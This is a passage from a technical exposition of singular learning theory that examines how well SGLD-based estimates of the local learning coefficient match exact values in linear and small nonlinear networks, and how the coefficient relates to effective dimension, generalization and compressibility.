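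The mean estimates are all within 3% of λ, and for the larger models they are far below half the number of weights. The formula also works in the first two rows, where the distribution is unrealizable. The best network with one hidden unit has a loss about 36 higher per example than the true distribution, but this difference is the same at both temperatures, so it cancels.

The last column is the standard deviation that 2,000 independent samples would produce, calculated from the gamma distribution for tK. It accounts for most of the observed spread, so the estimates vary mainly because of the sampler rather than differences between data sets. Those differences matter less for reduced-rank regression because it has odd parity, which makes the largest random term in Watanabe's theorem zero.

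The estimates for the larger models are slightly too low. Watanabe attributes this to terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the log log n term when m = 2. At n = 500, nβ is 80 and the multiplicity correction (m−1)/log(nβ) is 0.23. The two-temperature formula raises this to 0.27 because the correction differs slightly between the two temperatures.

- With four hidden units the shortfall is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.06, so the correction could explain nearly all of it.
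- With six units the shortfall is 0.47, with a standard error of 0.09, and the correction explains a little over half.
- With five units m is 1 and the correction is zero, but the estimate is still 0.26 too low, about four standard errors.

So something besides multiplicity lowers the estimates when there are spare hidden units, possibly short chains. Watanabe's sampler proposed changes of about 0.0012 per weight and accepted fewer than half of them. Over the whole run, a weight in a flat direction would have moved by only about 0.4, while the prior had a standard deviation of 10.

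The same experiment also shows how the ordinary estimator performs at one temperature. Watanabe reports the average of WBIC − nL_n(w0) for the models that can reproduce the truth. Dividing this average by log n gives λ̂ with L_n(w0) as the reference loss.

| Hidden units | λ | Two temperatures | One temperature, reference L_n(w0) | λ(1 − 1/log n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
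| 4 | 15 | 14.69 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.74 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 16.53 | 14.1 | 14.3 |

These estimates are 15% to 17% too low. The last column shows values from the formula derived earlier for regular models, which fits the singular models almost as well. The bias comes from noise in the data, so a longer chain would not remove it.

### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the global learning coefficient λ of linear networks of any depth. It depends only on the layer widths and the rank r of the true input-output matrix. The first part, r(d_in + d_out − r)/2, is half the number of independent parameters in a matrix of rank r with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. The rest depends on the spare width of each layer (its width minus r). Only the narrowest layers affect it, so widening a hidden layer that is already wide enough leaves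 λ unchanged.

If all layers have the same width d and there are N weight matrices, the formula simplifies to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N+1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N),

where a is the remainder when N divides d − r. The last term is at most N/16. For Watanabe's model with six hidden units, d = 6, r = 3 and N = 2, which gives 13.5 + 3.375 + 0.125 = 17.

A network with ten matrices of width 1,000 and a true rank of 500 has ten million weights. Its λ is 443,750, less than a tenth of five million, which is half the number of weights. Adding more layers would lower λ slightly.

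### Networks with up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau note that the original work on the estimator had recovered known coefficients only in toy models with two parameters. They used Aoyagi's formula to test the estimator on large networks. For each network, they drew the depth and layer widths at random, drew the weights from a normal distribution, and reduced some of the weight matrices to a random lower rank. In every run, they used SGLD with γ = 1 and batches of 500, and kept only the last 10% of each chain. Lau and colleagues included the experiment in the later version of their paper.

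| Approximate number of parameters | Layers | Widths | n | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates followed the formula at every size, both at the parameter that generated the data and at one found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors for each size but do not tabulate them. Their main plot has logarithmic axes, which make moderate errors hard to see. When all widths equal d, λ lies between about d²/4 and d²/2, so even guessing 0.35d² for every network would put the points close to the line. The separate linear plots for each size are a stricter test.

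The experiment leaves out several difficulties of real networks, most importantly label noise. Without noise, L_n was exactly zero at the true parameter, so a bias like the 15% one in Watanabe's experiment could not occur. The agreement at trained parameters is also little evidence of how the estimator behaves on a network that has memorized noisy labels.

The short chains also had an easier task here than in an image classifier. The earlier calculation for a quadratic loss showed that a chain responds mainly to curvatures above 1/(ηTnβ). This threshold was between 0.003 and 0.023 for the linear networks, but 0.36 for the ResNet18 runs. The linear networks' inputs were also uniform between −10 and 10, and their variance of 33 makes the curvatures 33 times as large as they would be with standardized inputs.

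Lau and colleagues also tuned the step size separately for each model size, following recommendations that Furman and Lau had developed partly by using the known answers. The main diagnostic in these recommendations comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects numerical errors by rejecting some of its steps. SGLD rejects none, but one can still calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted each step. Both papers recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also advise increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, which is backwards, because low acceptance is a sign that the step is already too large.

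Some chains diverged even after tuning. Lau and colleagues cite these failures and limited computing resources to explain the number of runs. The reported accuracy therefore describes only the chains that did not diverge. All networks in a class also shared one step size, and some runs in each class had noticeably low acceptance probabilities.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with full-gradient MALA on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points. This suggests that minibatch gradients added little error, but it doesn't show that the estimates were correct, because nobody knows the network's true LLC. Both samplers also used the same step size, so they may have missed the same flat directions.

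### Special and generic parameters

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but the estimator targets the local one. Lau and colleagues point this out and say they do not expect the LLC to vary much among the global minima of a linear network. But the difference can be noticeable. In Watanabe's model with six hidden units, if A has rank 3 and B is invertible, small changes to A can change all 36 entries of BA independently, so the LLC is 36/2 = 18, while the global coefficient is 17. In the network with ten matrices of width 1,000, the LLC is 500,000, or 13% above the global coefficient, wherever nine matrices are invertible and only one has reduced rank.

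Lau and colleagues reduced the rank of each matrix with probability one half, which can produce similar points. At such a point, a perfect estimate would look too high compared with the formula, and an underestimate might look correct.

*From Global to Local* therefore describes the earlier comparison as a comparison with a lower bound. Its own benchmark uses results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, which give the exact LLC at any global minimum of a linear network with equal widths. The calculation requires the rank of every product of consecutive weight matrices. At **special** parameters, all these ranks equal r, and the LLC equals the global coefficient. **Generic** parameters have randomly chosen ranks and are less degenerate on average. Finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits the networks to about 10,000 parameters. The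 networks tested at special parameters have up to 100 million.

The benchmark used 100 test problems with n = 10⁶, γ = 1 and chains of 50,000 steps. It compared plain SGLD with two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter, using the rules of the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, and with two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. The table shows the results on the small networks, with each sampler at its most accurate step size.

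| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLD | Too low, with high variance | Accurate |
| SGLD with RMSProp or Adam | Roughly right, or slightly too high | Consistently too high, but with less variance |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate and more precise |

Short chains probably explain the behaviour of plain SGLD at special parameters. For four matrices of width 20 with a true rank of 10, λ = 181.5. Quadratic directions contribute 150 of this. The other 31.5 come from a spare 10 × 10 block in each matrix, and all four blocks are zero at the starting point. The loss depends on the product of the four blocks, so it rises only as the eighth power of their size. If ηT = 0.005, as in the smallest networks of Lau and colleagues, and inputs and noise have variance 1, the blocks do not move far enough to contribute more than about 2. The estimate would then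 be about 152, or 16% too low. Larger steps should help in principle, but in the benchmark they mainly caused more numerical failures.

On the large networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions did best. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked two networks' coefficients correctly. Plain SGLD also reached an average error near zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged there. Small steps make estimates too low and unstable large ones make them too high, so an average error of zero may only mean that these errors cancel.

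A step size that is too large is also easier to detect with the RMSProp version, because the estimates rise to many times d/2, where d is now the total number of parameters. No LLC can exceed d/2, so the failure is obvious even when the true value is unknown. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, with no such obvious sign.

The benchmark computes its reference loss on the first minibatch of 500 examples instead of the whole data set. With a million data points, this adds an error to the estimate of about 3,200 times the standard deviation of a single example's loss. The benchmark's estimates could be as accurate as they are only if the labels contained very little noise. With noisy labels, the reference loss needs to be computed on all the data.

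Deep linear networks also lack one kind of degeneracy. Their coefficient is always half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the set of minima. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. The loss w⁴, for example, has codimension 1 but a coefficient of 1/4. Success on linear networks therefore does not show that the estimator works at minima where the coefficient is below this bound.

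### Two parameters and very flat minima

The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues gives answers for minima of this kind. They studied a nonlinear network that uses the same 2 × 2 matrix in every layer, with entries θ1 + θ2, θ1² (twice) and θ2². Between layers, the network squares each number. The true function is zero, and the point of interest is θ1 = θ2 = 0.

A scaling argument gives the same coefficients as the algorithm. If θ1 has size ε and θ1 + θ2 has size ε², then every matrix entry has size ε² or less. With L layers the output multiplies together 2^L − 1 such entries, so the loss has size ε^(4(2^L − 1)). Parameters of this kind fill an area of size ε³. The volume exponent is therefore

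λ = 3/(4(2^L − 1)).

The table compares the exact values with SGLD estimates at γ = 1. The last column shows how large θ1 must be before the loss reaches about 1/(nβ), for nβ = 72,400.

| Layers | Power of ε in the loss | Exact λ | Estimate | Relative error | Size of θ1 needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% | 0.39 |
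| 3 | 28 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 124 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% | 0.91 |

Every estimate was too low. Results were similar for networks that raise numbers to the third or fourth power instead of squaring them. Their errors were 38% to 63% at two or more layers, and the sampler failed on the largest of these networks.

The main problem again seems to be that the chains are too short. With a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, a freely moving parameter spreads by only about 0.32, which is far enough for one layer but not for more. This fits the jump in error between the first two rows. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that they used the same settings throughout and that SGLD estimates are sensitive to them. The results therefore show how badly an untuned run can fail, but we can't use them to judge how accurate a tuned run would be.

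The LLCs of ordinary nonlinear networks are unknown. As a partial check, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose freezing all but two weights of a large network and computing the exact coefficient for those two. The method requires a polynomial that stays within constant factors of the excess loss near the minimum. Where one exists, the method would allow a test inside a nonlinear network, but only on a two-dimensional slice of its parameters.

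## Reading the estimate as an effective dimension

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters. By analogy, people often call 2λ the effective number of parameters of a singular model, and it can be far below the actual number. An early version of the paper that introduced the estimator, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), reported LLC estimates of about 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million weights trained on MNIST. That would be about 2,000 effective parameters, or 0.1% of the weights.

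### Where 2λ takes the place of d

In the free energy, the penalty (d/2) log n becomes λ log n. The same replacement occurs in the error of Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over the ordinary posterior. The probability that this average gives to the next data point is the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of n points. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over data sets gives an exact identity for every n:

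expected loss on a new point = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n].

The fit term contributes L(w0), and the penalty contributes λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. The expected loss is therefore about L(w0) + λ/n. This shortcut omits the remainder in the free energy, which could in principle change by a similar amount from n to n + 1. Watanabe proves the result by a different route that requires relatively finite variance but not a realizable distribution.

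The table lists the quantities in which λ replaces d/2, and two that also involve the singular fluctuation ν at β = 1. It omits multiplicity terms, and its regular column assumes a realizable distribution.

| Quantity | Regular model | General case | Needs Bayesian learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of parameters with excess loss below ε | ε^(d/2) | ε^λ | No |
| Penalty in the free energy | (d/2) log n | λ log n | Yes |
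| Excess loss of the Bayesian prediction | d/(2n) | λ/n | Yes |
| Excess loss of a single draw from the posterior | d/n | (λ + ν)/n | Yes |
| Test loss minus training loss, Bayesian prediction | d/n | 2ν/n | Yes |

Only the first row is about geometry alone, so it holds however the network was trained. The last row matters because many papers use "generalization error" for the gap between test and training loss. Even in Bayesian learning, ν rather than λ determines that gap. λ/n is the excess over the best parameter's population loss.

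The λ/n law also has a local version. Lau and colleagues show that if the posterior stays near w*, the expected loss is L(w*) + λ(w*)/n. They point out that the LLC therefore does not determine test error by itself. With 50,000 examples, lowering the LLC by 500 reduces the expected loss by 0.01, so a minimum with that lower LLC would still predict worse if its population loss were 0.02 higher.

Ordinary training produces a single parameter ŵ, and in a singular model its excess loss can be much larger than λ/n. In the earlier model with 1,000 nearly independent features, λ is 1/2, so the Bayesian prediction has an average excess loss of about 0.5/n for large n. The parameter that best fits the training data has an average excess loss of about 6/n. In a regular, realizable model, both averages would be about d/(2n).

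### Why 2λ does not count directions

The loss w1² + w2⁴ rises in every direction from its minimum, so it has 2 non-flat directions. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rank 1 at the minimum. The rule for sums from the first section gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so 2λ is 1.5, which differs from both numbers because the quartic direction counts as half a parameter. In general, a direction in which the loss rises as w^(2k) counts as 1/k of a parameter.

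Counting flat directions can even put two minima in the wrong order. Lau and colleagues use the loss

(w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2²)⁴,

which is zero along the line w1 = 1 and at the origin. A point on the line has one flat direction and one quadratic one, so 2λ = 1. The origin is an isolated minimum with no flat direction, but the loss there rises as the eighth power of the distance, so 2λ = 1/2. The origin is therefore the more degenerate of the two. In 500 repetitions with 1,000 data points each, the estimates clustered around the true values and on average had the right order.

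The effective dimension also depends on how directions interact. The loss a²b² is zero along both axes, so changing either weight has no effect on the loss while the other is held at zero. But changing both at once raises the loss, so 2λ = 1.

The rank of the Hessian still gives useful bounds. Suppose the rank at w* is ρ. Near w*, a smooth change of coordinates puts the excess loss in the form

u_1² + … + u_ρ² + g(v),

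where v holds the other d − ρ coordinates and g has no quadratic terms. By the rule for sums, λ is ρ/2 plus the coefficient of g, which cannot be negative. So λ is at least ρ/2.

For the upper bound, note that g is never negative, because w* is a minimum. It therefore has no cubic terms either, since a cubic term changes sign when v does and would dominate close to zero. So g rises no faster than a multiple of |v|⁴, and its coefficient is at most (d − ρ)/4. Together,

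ρ/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + ρ)/4 ≤ d/2.

λ equals the lower bound only if g is zero everywhere near w*, which means the minima form a smooth surface and the loss is quadratic in the directions leading away from it. λ equals d/2 only if the Hessian has full rank. The example w1² + w2⁴ reaches the middle bound, (2 + 1)/4.

These bounds are far apart when the rank is low. For networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani gives a tighter upper bound on 2λ and explains it by analogy with shopping on a budget. For example, a network with one input, one output, nine tanh units and no biases has the output Σa_i tanh(b_i x). Expanding this in powers of x gives coefficients proportional to Σa_i b_i, Σa_i b_i³, Σa_i b_i⁵ and so on. If the true function is zero, all of these must be small.

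An upper bound on 2λ comes from comparing the powers of b in the coefficients with the number of input weights, here nine. The three lowest powers, 1, 3 and 5, add up to nine, so 2λ is at most 3 when all the weights are zero. With a single input, this bound matches the known exact value. The network has 18 weights and its Hessian at that point has rank zero, so rank alone would place 2λ between 0 and 9.

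### Adding layers can lower the coefficient

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, prove that 2λ in deep linear networks equals the codimension of the set of best parameters. This is a whole number, roughly the number of independent constraints that a parameter must satisfy to be optimal. The table applies their formula to networks in which every layer has width 10 and the true matrix has rank r.

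| Weight matrices | Number of weights | 2λ, r = 0 | 2λ, r = 5 | 2λ, r = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

All these networks can compute the same functions. When r = 0, a single matrix must have all 100 entries equal to zero. With two matrices, the first can have rank 5, which takes 25 constraints, and the second can send the remaining five-dimensional image to zero, which takes another 50, for a total of 75. With ten matrices, each can lower the rank by one, which takes 1, 2, …, 10 constraints, for a total of 55. Adding more layers does not reduce this total.

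The saving depends on how simple the true function is and disappears when the true matrix has full rank. The table gives global coefficients, and the LLC at a particular best parameter can be higher.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also prove that, for r = 0, reordering the layer widths doesn't change 2λ. For example, 2λ is 19 for networks with widths 10, 2, 10 and 2, 10, 10, although the first has 40 weights and can represent a 36-dimensional set of matrices, while the second has 120 weights and can represent a 20-dimensional set.

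*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* shows that giving every unit in a deep linear network a bias raises 2λ only by the number of output units, because a change in the output biases can cancel the effect of the hidden biases. In the ten-matrix network above, adding 100 biases raises 2λ by only 10.

Depth can have the same effect in nonlinear networks, as in the two-parameter examples of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues. Lau and colleagues plot λ for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and find that it falls as layers are added, but the plot does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of narrow layers. They draw each width at random between 100 and 2,000, so a deeper network is more likely to contain a very narrow layer, which limits both the rank and λ.

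### Comparison with measures of flatness

Most older measures of flatness use the Hessian. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures, and its log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. PAC-Bayes sharpness is the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise of a fixed size perturbs the weights. The table compares these measures on six two-parameter losses. The noise in the last column has a standard deviation of 0.1.

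| Excess loss | 2λ | Hessian rank | Trace | Log-determinant | Average rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½w1² + ½w2² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50w1² + 50w2² | 2 | 2 | 200 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| w1² + w2⁴ | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | −∞ | 0.0103 |
| w1² | 1 | 1 | 2 | −∞ | 0.010 |
| w1²w2² | 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0.0001 |
| (w1² + w2²)⁴ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0.000004 |

The trace and the average rise differ a hundredfold between the first two losses, although 2λ is the same. The third and fourth losses differ from the first in 2λ but have nearly the same trace and average rise.

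The log-determinant of the Hessian is minus infinity at every degenerate minimum, so it cannot compare them. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a measure of neural network complexity. Lau and colleagues object that the approximation behind the proposal fails for singular models, and that dropping the near-zero eigenvalues does not fix it. They add that even when the approximation works, curvature affects the free energy only through a term that does not grow with n.

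That last objection is weaker at realistic sample sizes. Compare two regular minima with 1,000 parameters each, one with every curvature equal to 1 and the other with every curvature equal to 0.01. They have the same LLC, so at n = 1,000,000 the LLC term adds about 6,900 to the free energy of both. But half the log-determinant of the Hessian, which also enters the free energy, is about 2,300 lower for the flatter minimum. If the two have the same loss, the posterior will overwhelmingly favour the flatter one despite their equal LLCs.

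**PAC-Bayes sharpness** has the same form as the estimator, but with a fixed Gaussian in place of the posterior. The fixed Gaussian has the advantage that it can be used in a guarantee. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a randomly perturbed network in terms of its training error and the distance between the distribution of perturbed weights and a prior chosen in advance. The bound holds for any sample size and any training method. No such guarantee exists for λ̂. However, PAC-Bayes bounds can be loose. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) cites one from 2017 that limited a digit classifier's error to 0.161 when the actual error was 0.018.

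### What an estimate at finite nβ and γ counts

Everything above concerns λ itself, but the estimate λ̂ also depends on nβ, γ and the length of the chain, so 2λ̂ is an effective dimension only at those settings. The MNIST estimates of about 1,000 came from chains of 400 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier, a direction with curvature below about 0.09 would have contributed less than half its share, so the figure of 2,000 effective parameters mainly describes the steeper directions. Lau and colleagues also found that longer chains gave higher estimates.

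The settings also determine whether 2λ̂ can replace d in the formulas for prediction and free energy. The λ/n law applies to the ordinary posterior, whose samples have an excess loss of roughly λ/n. With β = 1/log n, the excess loss of the estimator's samples is greater by a factor of log n, which is 11 for 60,000 examples. With the nβ of 21.7 used for language models, it is about 46,000 times the λ/n value for a million data points. Using λ̂ in the law assumes that λ̂ stays the same across this range of losses. The free energy formula also depends on λ̂ being nearly constant.

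Changing γ gives a further check. *Almost Bayesian* notes that enlarging the neighbourhood cannot raise the LLC, so if weakening the Gaussian raises the estimate, the likely reason is that directions it had suppressed now contribute. The estimate then still depends partly on γ, and it is safer to report it with the settings than as a parameter count.

### Generalization in networks trained by gradient descent

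The theory does not imply that a network trained by gradient descent has an excess loss of λ/n, and Lau and colleagues describe the link to generalization outside Bayesian learning as unknown. Their MNIST experiment shows why a simple rule linking the LLC to generalization is unlikely. The estimates rose during training and then levelled off, while the networks went from guessing to classifying nearly every training digit correctly. Within a run, a higher LLC went with better predictions because the loss was falling.

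The most direct recent evidence for a link comes from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to predict well on new data. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer and squared activations that learn addition modulo a prime p. It reports that LLC estimates made from the training data track the onset of generalization and correlate with how severe the delay is under different training settings.

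*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also derives exact coefficients under certain assumptions. At a typical solution, a hidden unit has 3p weights but adds only 3p − 1 to 2λ, since rescaling its weights leaves its output unchanged. With p = 97 and 100 hidden units, 2λ is 29,000 for 29,100 weights, so a typical solution is hardly degenerate. A much lower LLC requires a special solution that uses fewer distinct units. The paper suggests counting only those units, but this can underestimate the LLC. In Watanabe's linear networks, a fourth hidden unit raised λ from 13.5 to 15 even though it was not needed to represent the true function.

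The paper explains grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. The difference in LLC can explain why the posterior puts more mass on the generalizing region when both fit the training data equally well. It does not show that λ/n causes the difference in test loss, because the memorizing solution's high population loss L(w*) alone accounts for its poor predictions. The correlation is evidence that the LLC can indicate a change of solution in these small networks, but it does not test the λ/n law.

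Other results suggest that no single coefficient describes the error of a trained network. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured the gap between training and test loss in small, fully trained networks on synthetic data. The gap went through two phases as the number of training examples n grew, and it seemed to fall as fast as 1/n only beyond roughly 10,000 examples. An effective dimension inferred from the gap at a smaller n would have given wrong predictions at a larger n. This does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, which concerns Bayesian prediction in the limit of large n.

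*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* predicts the generalization gap from the course of training instead of the geometry at the end. It splits the gap into contributions from different directions, which accumulate during training. The gap stays small if the network's initial errors lie mainly in directions that contribute little. For a network trained on 1,100 MNIST digits, the estimated gap in cross-entropy was 0.43 and the measured gap was 0.42. The calculation does not use the LLC, and the paper does not test whether the two are related.

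A broader test would compare many networks that differ in architecture and training. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues did this for 40 complexity measures and found that many correlated poorly with generalization, some negatively. Their study predates the LLC estimator, and nobody seems to have repeated it at that scale with the LLC included.

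## Reading the estimate as a description length

λ can also be read as a number of bits. Suppose two people both know the loss function and a ball around w*, and one wants to tell the other where in the ball the loss is low. Each bit can halve the volume still in question, so picking out a region that fills a share s of the ball takes −log2 s bits. For the region with excess loss below ε, the volume law with m = 1 gives

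−log2(share of the ball) ≈ λ log2(1/ε) + constant.

Lau and colleagues say informally that halving an already small ε takes λ more bits. So λ measures the bits needed to refine a parameter that is already nearly right, while the constant includes the bits needed to get near it.

For w1² + w2² in the unit disc, a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴ takes 13.3 bits, and each further halving of ε adds exactly one bit. For w1²w2⁴ in the square used earlier, the same tolerance takes 2.4 bits, and the next halving adds 0.24 bits, close to λ = 1/4. If the multiplicity is above 1, each halving adds slightly less than λ bits at any finite ε.

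### The free energy as the length of a message

A well-designed code can give a message of probability p a length of about −log2 p bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model and a prior, and the sender wants to transmit n data points. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model and prior together give the data, so the message takes F_n nats. One nat is 1.44 bits. (This assumes discrete data, such as tokens or class labels. For continuous data the length also depends on how finely one rounds them.)

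The sender can transmit the points one at a time, encoding each with the Bayesian prediction from the points before it. After k points, the next one adds about L(w0) + λ/k to the message length on average, by the prediction law in the previous section. Adding up λ/k for k from 1 to n gives about λ log n. The term nL_n(w0) in the free energy is the length the message would have if the sender and receiver both knew w0 from the start, and λ log n is the extra length needed because they have to learn it along the way.

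With λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that extra description length is about 1,380 nats, or 1,990 bits (roughly 250 bytes). A regular model with d parameters needs (d/2) log n, or about 10 bits per parameter at this n. A million data points typically determine a regular parameter to within about 1/√n = 0.001, and writing a number to that precision takes about 10 bits. A regular model with a million parameters would therefore need about 10 million bits, 5,000 times as many as the singular model with λ = 100.

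### Sending the model first

The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. It often uses a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits a distribution and then the data encoded with it. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues construct such a code for singular models:

1. Both people agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within ε of one on the list. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra nats per data point that one pays for encoding with the wrong distribution.
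2. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword of length log(total volume/V), where V is the volume of parameters whose distributions are within ε of it. Distributions that many parameters can represent get short codewords.
3. The sender finds the distribution in the model that fits the data best, sends the codeword of a nearby entry on the list, and then sends the data.

A coarser list shortens the codeword but lengthens the data. The combined extra cost is roughly nε + λ log(1/ε), which is smallest at ε = λ/n. Any fixed multiple of 1/n gives the same leading terms, and with that choice the message exceeds the length under the true distribution by

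λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

plus a bounded remainder. These are the same terms as in the free energy, but here λ log n is literally the length of the codeword for the model.

The proof assumes a realizable distribution, a finite set of possible outcomes, and a fixed positive lower bound on every outcome's probability. It also assumes independent data, which the paper calls "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. Treating each block of context as one data point makes independence a more reasonable assumption for pretraining, but not for fine-tuning or a model's behavior on long outputs.

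### Compressing Pythia models

The theorem is about messages that carry data, while engineers who compress a network want to store its weights in less space. Urdshals and colleagues connect the two with a less formal argument. Round every weight to a grid with spacing h, so that each grid cell has volume h^d. If that volume must not exceed the volume of the region with excess loss below ε, each weight needs about

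(λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits.

But a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region. For example, a model with loss w1² and 999 other weights that have no effect has λ = 1/2, so the formula gives 0.0005 log2(1/ε) bits per weight. Rounding w1 accurately enough takes about ½ log2(1/ε) bits, and a uniform grid uses the same number for every other weight, so the formula is too low by a factor of 1,000.

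The experiments used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. To compress a model, the researchers clipped its weights to a fixed range and rounded them to evenly spaced levels, choosing the range that did the least damage. They recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

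| Method | What they recorded | How it changed as the LLC estimate rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding, best clipping range | Levels needed | Rose, nearly in a straight line over part of training |
| Rounding, no clipping | Levels needed | Rose, but further from a straight line |
| Replacing matrices by low-rank products | Share of parameters needed | Mostly rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model |
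| Noise proportional to each weight | Noise tolerated | Mostly fell |
| Equal noise on all weights | Noise tolerated | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | No threshold | Loss curves were too irregular |

Checkpoints with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. For the first method, straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), but the fits excluded checkpoints outside the linear range.

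Training time could produce much of this agreement. The number of levels rose steadily with the training step, as did the LLC estimate for most of the models, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. Comparing networks trained for the same number of steps from different random starts would be a stronger test.

The straight lines also do not confirm the formula, which makes the number of bits linear in λ. The fits instead use the number of levels, which is exponential in the bits. The magnitudes disagree even more. At ε = 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, so an estimate of 500 for the largest model would imply 0.00000007 bits per weight, whereas a weight that can take two values needs one bit.

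Ordinary sharpness may be a better explanation. Rounding to a spacing of Δ gives each weight an error with variance of about Δ²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by Δ²/24 times the sum of its curvatures. The estimates used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At those settings, an exact sampler would count a direction fully only if its curvature were well above 10, and flatter directions would contribute in proportion to their curvature. Both measurements would then grow with the sum of the curvatures, regardless of the volume exponent.

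The estimates also reflect networks with much higher loss than the compression experiments allowed. The estimates were in the hundreds, and with nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks had a loss 3.3 nats per token above the checkpoint's. The compression experiments allowed a rise of only 0.5 nats per token.

The estimates are far too small to be literal description lengths. With λ = 500 and a hundred million contexts, λ log n comes to about 13,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes, for a model with billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values as an open problem. Another open problem is that nobody fully understands how the inverse temperature affects the estimates, so the paper compares only checkpoints of the same model, estimated with the same settings. The experiments support using the estimate to rank those checkpoints by compressibility, but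 not using it as a count of bits.

### The missing constants

Even an exact λ leaves out a constant that can be large. For regular models, Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, cite a bound that includes it. The expected extra length is at most

(d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(w0) + log(1/φ(w0)),

plus a vanishing term, where I(w0) is the Fisher information matrix and φ the prior density. Take d = 200 and n = 1,000,000, so that λ log n is again 1,380 nats, and let I(w0) be the identity matrix. If the prior is uniform and allows each parameter a range of width 2, the bound is 1,336 nats. If the range is 20, it is 1,797. Widening the prior adds 460 nats, or 664 bits, without changing λ.

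In networks with millions of weights, the neglected terms could be much larger than λ log n. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the errors of the asymptotic formula at finite n can be very large in such high-dimensional models. Multiplying a single estimate by log n also assumes that the estimate would be the same at every temperature. Using the area under the curve of λ̂ against log β, described earlier, avoids this assumption.

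*From SLT to AIT* derives a bound that drops nothing and holds for any n. Let s be the prior probability of the parameters whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible data point. These parameters alone contribute at least s·e^(−nε) times the likelihood at w* to the marginal likelihood. Therefore

F_n ≤ nL_n(w*) + nε + log(1/s).

The data don't need to be independent, so the bound still applies if, for example, a classifier trained on outdoor photographs later receives indoor ones. But matching on every possible data point is much stricter than having a similar average loss. In a regular model, log-probabilities change in proportion to the distance from w*, while the average loss changes with the square of that distance. The term log(1/s) is then about d log(1/ε), twice what the volume law would give.

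### A lookup table that costs almost nothing

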